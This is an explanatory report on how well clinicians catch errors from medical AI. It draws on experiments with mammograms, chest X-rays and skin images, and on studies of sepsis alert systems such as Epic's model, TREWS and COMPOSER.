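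Inexperienced radiologists corrected an average of two to three of the 12 wrong suggestions, and very experienced ones corrected five to six. The last column shows the results of the formula from the start of this report if the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, as it was in the second set of mammograms. Accepting every suggestion would produce 30 errors per 100 cases, so the two less experienced groups did worse than the fake AI and the most experienced group did only slightly better. At these rates, review by very experienced radiologists lowers the error rate only if the AI is wrong in more than about 28% of cases, and review by inexperienced ones only if it is wrong in more than half.

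These figures probably understate how well the radiologists did. A reader who chose a neighbouring BI-RADS category was counted as wrong, even if the patient's care would have been the same. A radiologist could also reject a wrong suggestion and then pick a different wrong category, so subtracting the catch rate from 100% doesn't show how often radiologists followed wrong advice. A later simulation with trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, avoids this problem by counting automation bias only when the trainee's answer matches the AI's wrong one.

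Dratsch and colleagues compared cases with right and wrong AI suggestions, rather than readings with and without AI. The radiologists misread about a fifth of the mammograms even when the suggestion was correct, so they would surely have misread some of the 12 with wrong suggestions without any advice. The experiment therefore measures how often radiologists caught wrong suggestions, but not how many of their errors the advice caused.

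### Wrong advice from a machine or a colleague

Doctors may find it hard to ignore advice, whoever gives it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays with a short clinical description and a suggested diagnosis, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

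Both groups of doctors did much worse with inaccurate advice, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they relied on it just as much. A hospital therefore can't assume that radiologists who are sceptical of AI will resist its bad advice. The researchers suspect that any suggested diagnosis anchors doctors, who then look for features that fit it. Doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, whereas software can show its answer before they start.

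About 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice and about 28% rejected neither. The remaining 44% must have rejected one of the two, so on average the radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong advice. Of the other doctors, 17% rejected both and 42% rejected neither, which gives an average of about 38% by the same calculation.

Gaube and colleagues interpret the spread as a sign that some doctors are consistently susceptible to wrong advice. But each doctor received only two wrong suggestions, so susceptibility is hard to distinguish from bad luck. If every radiologist had an even chance of catching each error, about 25% would catch both, 25% neither and 50% one, which is close to what happened. Nothing the researchers measured about the doctors, including their experience, predicted who was susceptible.

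Inaccurate advice had a particularly large effect in two cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of a lung, areas where doctors are known to overlook disease. Review may therefore be weakest when the AI and the doctor are both likely to go wrong.

### How radiologists combine a probability with their own view

Real AI products often give a probability instead of a diagnosis. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2023) studied how radiologists use such probabilities. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The predictions came from CheXpert, an academic model from 2019, and the researchers did not plant errors in them. They judged each answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists,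 because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but the AI's help in some cases and harm in others roughly cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it gave a middling probability. It also tended to help them when they had been unsure and to harm their performance when they had been correctly confident that the condition was absent.

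Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log-odds before)

Someone who combines the two sources perfectly has *b* = *d* = 1. The estimates for the radiologists were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, and the AI's output provides enough new evidence to multiply the odds by eight. She should raise her estimate to 67%, but with the estimated weights she would raise it only to about 34%.

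Radiologists who give good advice too little weight lose some of its value but still move in the right direction, so this mistake doesn't explain why the AI made some readings worse. The harm comes from a second mistake, which is that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If a harmless shadow raises both the radiologist's estimate of disease and the AI's, she counts the same evidence twice. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates of disease. According to the model, combining the two sources correctly would have lowered them.

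Doctors can give an AI too little weight overall and still make some errors by following it. Warning these radiologists to trust the AI less would have made them underweight it even more, and it wouldn't have taught them when its agreement with them meant little. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

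### Does experience protect against AI errors?

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used data on 140 radiologists from the same experiment to see who benefited. The AI's effect varied a lot between radiologists. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest radiology nor previous use of AI tools predicted it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own didn't reliably gain more either.

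That last result depends on measuring each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another, as Yu and colleagues did. If a good radiologist has a lapse and misjudges an X-ray, she will probably do better on her second reading of it, with or without AI. Using the same cases for both measurements would make her look like a weak reader whom the AI had helped. When Yu and colleagues deliberately analyzed the data this way, a strong but false link appeared between low skill and benefit from AI. This error may partly explain earlier reports that AI mainly helps weaker readers.

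The size of the AI's error was a better predictor. When the AI's probability was within 20 percentage points of the experts' figure, the radiologists' own estimates improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was 40 to 60 points off, their estimates got worse by 3.6 points, and when it was more than 80 points off, by nearly 17. The largest errors were rare, with 371 readings compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate group. The radiologists evidently couldn't reliably recognise even very large errors.

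This is compatible with the mammogram experiment, in which the most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, because the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues averaged over all cases, and the AI was roughly right in most of them, so even if experienced radiologists were better at resisting a few bad errors, the average would barely change.

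A small experiment with brain scans supports the view that experience helps readers resist AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. For the scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

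Experience probably helps radiologists catch the software's errors, but a hospital can't use seniority to decide who should have it. Even the most experienced group in the mammogram experiment missed more than half of the wrong suggestions.

### Skin images

Dermatology experiments often have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, so researchers can directly measure how often doctors abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing wrong advice.

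In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) first had 302 participants sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Most were dermatologists, and the rest included trainees and general practitioners. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis. In a second study, with 155 participants, the researchers altered some of the AI's output to favour a random wrong diagnosis. Accuracy rose by a median of 9.5% with the genuine predictions and fell by a median of 6.3% with the altered ones. The altered output misled participants at every level of experience, including those with more than ten years of experience examining skin lesions with a magnifying instrument.

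When the AI's first choice differed from theirs, experts changed their diagnosis about 30% of the time if they had been confident and 54% if they hadn't, so confidence gave them some protection against wrong advice. The least experienced participants tended to switch to the AI's diagnosis even when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues point out that doctors need to trust the AI to benefit from its good advice, but that trust also exposes them to its bad advice.

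Wrong suggestions did less harm in a larger experiment, reported in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024), whose participants included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians. The doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses for a photograph of a skin disease, then saw one suggestion from the AI. They could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis. On the eight main diseases, the suggestion raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care physicians, even though this version of the AI was right only 47% of the time.

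When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of both groups fell by only 1.2 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with the AI's wrong one in fewer than 2% of cases, but few of their initial diagnoses were correct. If the 2% refers to all cases with a wrong suggestion, as it seems to, dermatologists could have abandoned up to about 7% of their correct diagnoses and primary-care physicians up to about 15%, which are still low rates. When all three of a doctor's own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists made the AI's wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time and primary-care physicians 14%. These changes wouldn't have lowered their measured accuracy, but they could still matter to a patient if the new mistake led to more harmful treatment.

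Groh and colleagues mainly tested whether AI would reduce the accuracy gap between light and dark skin. Without AI, dermatologists and primary-care physicians were both about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. The AI was about equally accurate on all skin tones, yet its suggestions widened the gap by about five points for primary-care physicians and did not significantly affect it for dermatologists. The researchers suggest that generalists may not know enough about how diseases look on dark skin to rule out a suggestion. A regulator that tests only the software for fairness would miss this effect, because it results from how doctors use the software.

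*How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports a similar difference between specialists and generalists in skin cancer detection. AI increased generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5%, but their specificity fell by 6.3%, so they raised more false alarms. Dermatologists' sensitivity rose only from 84.2% to 86.3%, and they kept or improved their specificity. Generalists have more to gain than dermatologists from an AI that is usually right, but they seem less able to reject its false alarms.

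### When the software misses a cancer

In most of the experiments above, the AI stated something false. Software can also cause an omission error by leaving a cancer unmarked. Radiologists have faced this risk since the 1990s with computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious spots on mammograms. The FDA approved the first CAD product in 1998, and CAD spread quickly after Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began to pay more for its use in 2002. Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram themselves first and then check the marks, most of which fell on harmless features.

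In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers the mammograms of 60 women, half of whom had cancer. They chose the cases so that CAD's output was wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same mammograms without CAD. Readers with CAD found fewer of the cancers, and the difference was greatest where the software had failed to mark the cancer correctly. Because the two groups were different people, differences in skill may explain some of the gap, but omission errors would produce this pattern. A related British project, *Multidisciplinary study of CAD use in mammography*, found that CAD had a negligible effect on average but helped in some cases and did harm in others.

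Results from US clinics were disappointing too. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) followed 43 facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that change could have been due to chance.

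*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with or without CAD by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was significantly lower with it. Neither study assigned CAD at random, so other differences between clinics could have affected the results. But if CAD had been as useful as its promoters hoped, a study of this many mammograms should have found some benefit.

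Today's AI is far more accurate than CAD was and has done better in screening trials, but a 2026 experiment suggests that radiologists still tend to miss what the software misses. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the experiment, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers selected cases that the product had actually got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 false alarms.

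On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This is among the clearest evidence that wrong output causes errors, because the same readers had found most of these cancers without AI. They always used the AI in the second round, so a change in their habits between rounds could explain part of the drop. Eye tracking showed that their gaze made slightly fewer and shorter pauses on these cases when they had the AI, which fits with them searching less thoroughly.

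Unexpectedly, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged. These mammograms had evidently looked suspicious to the readers too. The product also attached a score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram with scores from 10% to 35%, the number of readers who wrongly marked something for recall fell from six to two.

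Yu and colleagues found almost the opposite with chest X-rays, where readings suffered more when the AI's probability was too high than when it was too low. But in their study, a "too low" probability was often one below an expert panel's uncertain estimate, which is very different from missing a proven cancer. Chen's result is probably the better guide for breast screening. It means that a maker who reduces false marks by accepting more missed cancers could make review less effective.

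AI can also reassure a radiologist without changing the diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees explained why they revised their mammogram assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked about as often as they said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A doctor whose confidence rises this way has no new evidence from the image but may be less likely to seek a second opinion.

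### How well do these results apply to a clinic?

Experiments usually plant errors much more often than a good product would make them. The AI was wrong on 30% of the main set of mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and the advice was wrong on 25% of the chest X-rays in the one by Gaube and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice, partly because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. The high error rate probably makes doctors look better at catching errors than they would be in a clinic, since people become suspicious when they see frequent mistakes. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment would have made the radiologists less suspicious, but probably only slightly.

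Cancer was also more common in the experiments than in ordinary screening, where fewer than 1 in 100 women have it. Half of the women in Alberdi's experiment had cancer, as did half of those in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024). A reader who expects cancer in every other case will probably search an unmarked mammogram more carefully than one who has just seen 200 healthy women.

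How researchers choose the errors matters as much as how many there are. Tschandl and colleagues altered the AI's output on images it had classified correctly, which were probably easier than average for doctors too. Real AI errors tend to occur on difficult or unusual images, where doctors are also less certain, so randomly planted errors should be easier to catch. But AI sometimes fails on images that people read correctly. Chen's readers found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked alone, so in that experiment the difficulty of the images explains only part of their failure to catch the AI's errors.

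On the other hand, no patient depended on the answers, so the doctors may have made less effort than they would at work, which would make experiments underestimate the catch rate. The best evidence on this point, from Agarwal and colleagues, suggests that the effect was small. They offered some radiologists a bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. The participants were also about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. The threat of a lawsuit is harder to reproduce in an experiment. The research on jurors suggests that this threat gives radiologists a reason to accept doubtful flags, so they might follow more false alarms in practice than they did in the experiments.

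Doctors in these experiments also had less information than they would in a clinic. A dermatologist can normally touch the skin and ask how long a rash has been there, while Groh's participants had one photograph. More information should help doctors catch errors, but perhaps only slightly. When Agarwal and colleagues provided the patient's history, the radiologists' estimates moved only 4% closer to the experts' verdict.

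All of these estimates are imprecise because the samples are small, and they could be too high or too low. Dratsch's catch rates come from 12 mammograms and Chen's result from 14 missed cancers, so a few unusually persuasive errors could have changed either figure a lot. The dermatology studies had many more participants, but each participant in Tschandl's saw only two altered images in a set.

Doctors in the dermatology experiments committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 1 to 6 percentage points. For Chen's readers, sensitivity fell by 32 points. Answering first may well explain much of that difference, but the tasks were also very different, and Groh's participants learned the correct diagnosis after every image, which doctors in a clinic rarely do. Isolating the effect would require an experiment that varies only whether doctors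 answer before or after seeing the advice.

Most of the AI in these studies is also several years old. Newer systems make fewer errors, but doctors will probably trust them more, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes PanDerm, a more recent system that helped 41 clinicians raise their accuracy in diagnosing pigmented lesions from 69% to 80%. The system alone scored 81%. The study doesn't report separate results for wrong advice, but the totals imply that, compared with the system alone, the clinicians introduced about as many errors as they corrected.

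## What do clinicians do with sepsis alerts?

In the imaging experiments, doctors opened each case to read it, and the AI gave them an opinion about it. A sepsis alert interrupts a doctor or nurse who is probably busy with another patient, and it is usually false. Clinicians can therefore also fail as a check on the software by no longer responding to its alerts.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a 2026 study, reports 1.7 million adult hospital stays with sepsis a year in the US and cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, which work best when given early. But the early signs vary between patients, and a fever or a fast pulse can have many other causes.

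### From patient record to alarm

Aquino describes how the alert works at one US hospital. Every 15 minutes, the software scans the patient's electronic record and calculates a sepsis score. A score of at least 6% in the emergency department, or 8% on a ward, triggers a pop-up. The clinician can open a ready-made list of sepsis tests and treatments, or reply that the symptoms don't fit, the patient needs further assessment, or treatment is already under way.

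The hospital chooses the threshold. A low one catches more sepsis but produces more false alarms.

False alarms can heavily outnumber true ones when few patients have sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the current version of the most widely discussed sepsis model. About 4.1% of the University of Michigan patients in the analysis had sepsis. At the threshold the researchers used, sensitivity was 60% and specificity 83%. At those rates, 10,000 hospital visits would produce about 246 true alerts and 1,630 false ones.

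| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| No alarm | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

The model is fairly accurate, with an AUC of 0.82, but only 13% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 83% to about 97.4%.

The table counts each visit once, but the software keeps recalculating the score, and the typical Michigan patient received 93 scores. Only about one in 69 high scores came in the four hours before sepsis began. Hospitals can silence repeat alarms for several hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alarms more accurate.

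### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software for hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers including Andrew Wong published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a later review, reports a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model would have raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, yet it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

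Those figures don't show how much the model would have added to what doctors already knew. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients the model missed still got antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Together, these figures imply that doctors had failed to treat roughly 870 patients in time, and that the model flagged about a fifth of them. To find each of these flagged patients, staff would have had to respond to alarms in about 38 hospital stays, and the alarm might still have come too late to help.

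Epic disputed the findings and said a higher threshold would reduce false positives for doctors and nurses, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It would, but the model would then have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it was already missing. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but says its definition was imprecise because it relied on billing codes. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model's first version.

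### When software reads the doctor's suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, and the software scans those orders in the patient's record. A model can therefore score well by detecting that the doctor already suspects sepsis, a problem researchers call label leakage.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first Epic model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They calculated its accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

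| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal definition. When Kamran and colleagues counted only the model's scores from before the first such order, it predicted sepsis no better than chance.

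Early records contain less information, so leakage doesn't account for the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So predicting sepsis that early was hard even without leakage, and the Epic model's reliance on doctors' behaviour probably made its drop larger.

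A check is useful only if the two parties can make different mistakes. If a doctor orders a blood culture and the alarm then sounds, she may feel that the software has confirmed her suspicion, when it may only have detected her order. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made a similar mistake when they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. The danger is greater when the doctor doesn't suspect sepsis, because that is when she most needs a second opinion and the software is least likely to raise an alarm. She orders nothing, the score stays low, and the lack of an alarm seems to support her view.

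Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reports that, in a small emergency department study, Epic's model made no difference to how quickly patients with sepsis received antibiotics. Among the 21 patients who met the stricter definition of sepsis, doctors typically ordered antibiotics about five minutes before the model's score crossed the threshold.

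### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The range was 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the new model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians.

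This is a large improvement, and it answers much of the criticism by Kamran and colleagues. The new model can apparently give doctors information they haven't yet acted on. But its positive predictive value was only 13% to 26% at a threshold that missed 40% of sepsis cases. At Michigan, the researchers also had to exclude 30% of the patients with sepsis because they became septic within the first hour and had no blood count result. The model needs that result to make reliable predictions so early.

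The study is also limited by its definition of sepsis, which required that a patient had received both a culture and antibiotics. The results therefore show how often the new model's alarms came before doctors treated a patient for infection, but not whether the model would have found patients whose sepsis nobody recognised. And because staff saw the alarms during the study, an alarm could have prompted the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis.

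A prediction made before the formal onset of sepsis can still come after clinicians would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met Sepsis-3, the definition Wong and colleagues used.

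### How doctors responded to TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, prompts the doctor to record whether the patient has sepsis, so researchers can see how doctors responded to correct and incorrect alerts in real hospitals. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, followed 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals over two years. TREWS flagged 82% of patients with sepsis, and doctors or other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of all alerts.

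The researchers later used the records to identify which patients had sepsis. The table below follows from their totals, with some figures rounded.

| | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician dismissed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 5,388 | about 2,200 |
| Patient did not have sepsis | about 5,300 | about 15,400 |

Clinicians dismissed about 75% of the false alarms (the catch rate) and about 29% of the true ones (the wrongful override rate). Accepting every alert they evaluated would have led to about 20,600 errors, and their review reduced that to about 7,500. This is much better than the results of the radiology experiments, probably because doctors expect most sepsis alarms to be false and can examine the patient.

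The errors aren't equally serious, though. The 15,400 correct dismissals spared patients unnecessary treatment, but each of the 2,200 wrong ones could have delayed antibiotics for someone with sepsis. Some of those dismissals may have been right at the time, since an alert can come before sepsis develops. Some of the 5,300 apparent false confirmations may have been real cases that early treatment stopped before they met the criteria. The table also leaves out the 1,772 patients with sepsis for whom TREWS raised no alert.

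Clinicians were more likely to dismiss true alerts in the evening and overnight, and when patients were younger, lacked the key symptoms of sepsis, or were very ill in other ways. An early warning would be most valuable for patients without the usual symptoms, whose alerts also look most like mistakes.

### Do the alerts save lives?

The best-known evidence on clinicians' responses to sepsis alerts comes from a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues of TREWS, a sepsis alert system. It compared patients with sepsis whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alerts were confirmed later or never. After adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of 18.7%. The researchers did not assign patients to a fast or slow response, so the study was not a trial, although *When the algorithm passes the test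 but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, calls it one.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias for that reason. Doctors may respond faster when a patient is clearly infected or when the shift is well staffed, and either could affect survival even if the alert had no effect.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. In it, a fast response has no effect on mortality. Of 1,000 patients with obvious sepsis, 10% die, and of 1,000 patients whose sepsis is hidden by another serious illness, 20% die. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for obvious cases but only 50% for hidden ones. The prompt group then contains 800 obvious and 500 hidden cases, and 13.8% of them die. The slow group contains the other 200 obvious and 500 hidden cases, and 17.1% of them die. The difference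 is 3.3 points, the same as in the TREWS study, even though the speed of the response had no effect.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, so bias of this size would have to come from factors the records capture poorly, such as how ill a patient looks. Randomly assigning whether clinicians receive the alert would balance those factors too, on average. It would also show how patients fare without the alert, which is more useful to know and can't be learned by comparing fast and slow responses.

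COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model developed at the University of California San Diego, labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction, in order to reduce false alarms (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,217 patients with sepsis from before and after two emergency departments introduced COMPOSER. The alerts went to nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor. Mortality was 9.5% in the five months after the launch, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER.

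This design avoids comparing fast and slow responders, but it relies heavily on the model. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites. Boussina and colleagues also didn't study patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

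Randomised evidence is limited. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial at one centre in Thailand that randomised groups of patients. With a machine-learning alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. Boussina and colleagues mention a trial in which an algorithm reduced hospital deaths, but its 142 patients were too few to confirm the effect.

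In a small randomised project using Epic's score at MetroHealth in Cleveland, patients in the alert group reportedly spent more days alive and out of hospital. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic says that patients with sepsis there received antibiotics almost an hour faster. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. A mediocre model may therefore still help if the right people receive its alarms and act on them, but hospitals can't count on this, since the emergency department study found no effect.

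### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Some AI systems for sepsis recommend treatment instead of raising an alarm. Bad treatment advice can directly harm a patient, so researchers have tested it in simulations.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and could change the doses they had chosen. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

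The researchers asked whether the doctors would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases where doctors didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The colleague would probably have rejected it, but the experiment didn't test that.

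A catch rate of 83% is far higher than in most of the imaging experiments, and the study's design probably helped. The doctors chose their own doses first, were under no time pressure, and knew that nobody had tested the AI prospectively on patients. The unsafe advice was also meant to be recognisable, and a moderately wrong dose would be harder to spot. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, which covers the same simulation, reports that doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

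Rejecting a safe recommendation is not necessarily an error, because the doctor may choose another safe dose. No single dose is known to be best in sepsis, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely. If every rejection of safe advice did count as an error, review at these rates would reduce errors only if more than about 26% of the AI's recommendations were unsafe.

Pressure from colleagues can also weaken clinician review. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had rejected the unsafe advice then allowed it to be followed.

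*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which the AI's mistakes were less obvious. The researchers first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better overall than the doctors' original decisions, but it did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care doctors AI advice on six complex decisions. Doctors who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the AI, they would have chosen it 31.8% of the time.

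Clinician review clearly helped here. The researchers think weak advice prompted doctors to reconsider their own assessment, which would explain why doctors who received less prescriptive advice did worse, at 42.9%. Still, even the better group missed the best treatment in more than 40% of decisions, and comparing doctors who had the AI's advice with the AI alone doesn't show whether they would have done better without it.

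### Ignored alarms and trusted silence

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alarms after too many false or unhelpful ones. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. Staff at the hospital Aquino describes responded to about 50% to 60% of alerts within 30 minutes, according to CAP Today. Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, and nurses closed only about 6% of COMPOSER alerts without giving a reason. These figures measure different things, but they show that fatigue isn't inevitable. COMPOSER produced fewer than two alerts per nurse per month, which may help explain why nurses kept responding. Even with TREWS, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert after a day with many others.

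Automation bias leads to the opposite failure, in which clinicians accept a wrong dose the system suggests or assume a patient is fine because no alert has appeared. A doctor who habitually dismisses alerts can still make these mistakes.

Raising the alert threshold reduces alert fatigue, but more patients with sepsis get no alarm, and staff who trust the rarer alarms may watch those patients less closely. If the threshold is lowered, fewer cases are missed, but staff may stop reading the alarms. A better model can reduce both missed cases and alert fatigue, and so can sending alarms to someone with time to act on them. Counting how many alerts staff answer would reveal alert fatigue, but hospitals would also need to follow patients who had no alarm to detect misplaced reassurance.

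### Sepsis ImmunoScore and tools built into the record

The FDA treats sepsis alarms as medical devices, partly because they support urgent decisions. In April 2024 it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent already on the market. The software combines up to 22 measurements, including blood markers of inflammation, and places the patient in one of four risk groups. Healthcare Innovation's *Could an Effective AI Sepsis Tool Soon Be Widely Commercially Available?* (2024) describes the supporting study, published that November, as observational, so the study can't show that using the score saves lives.

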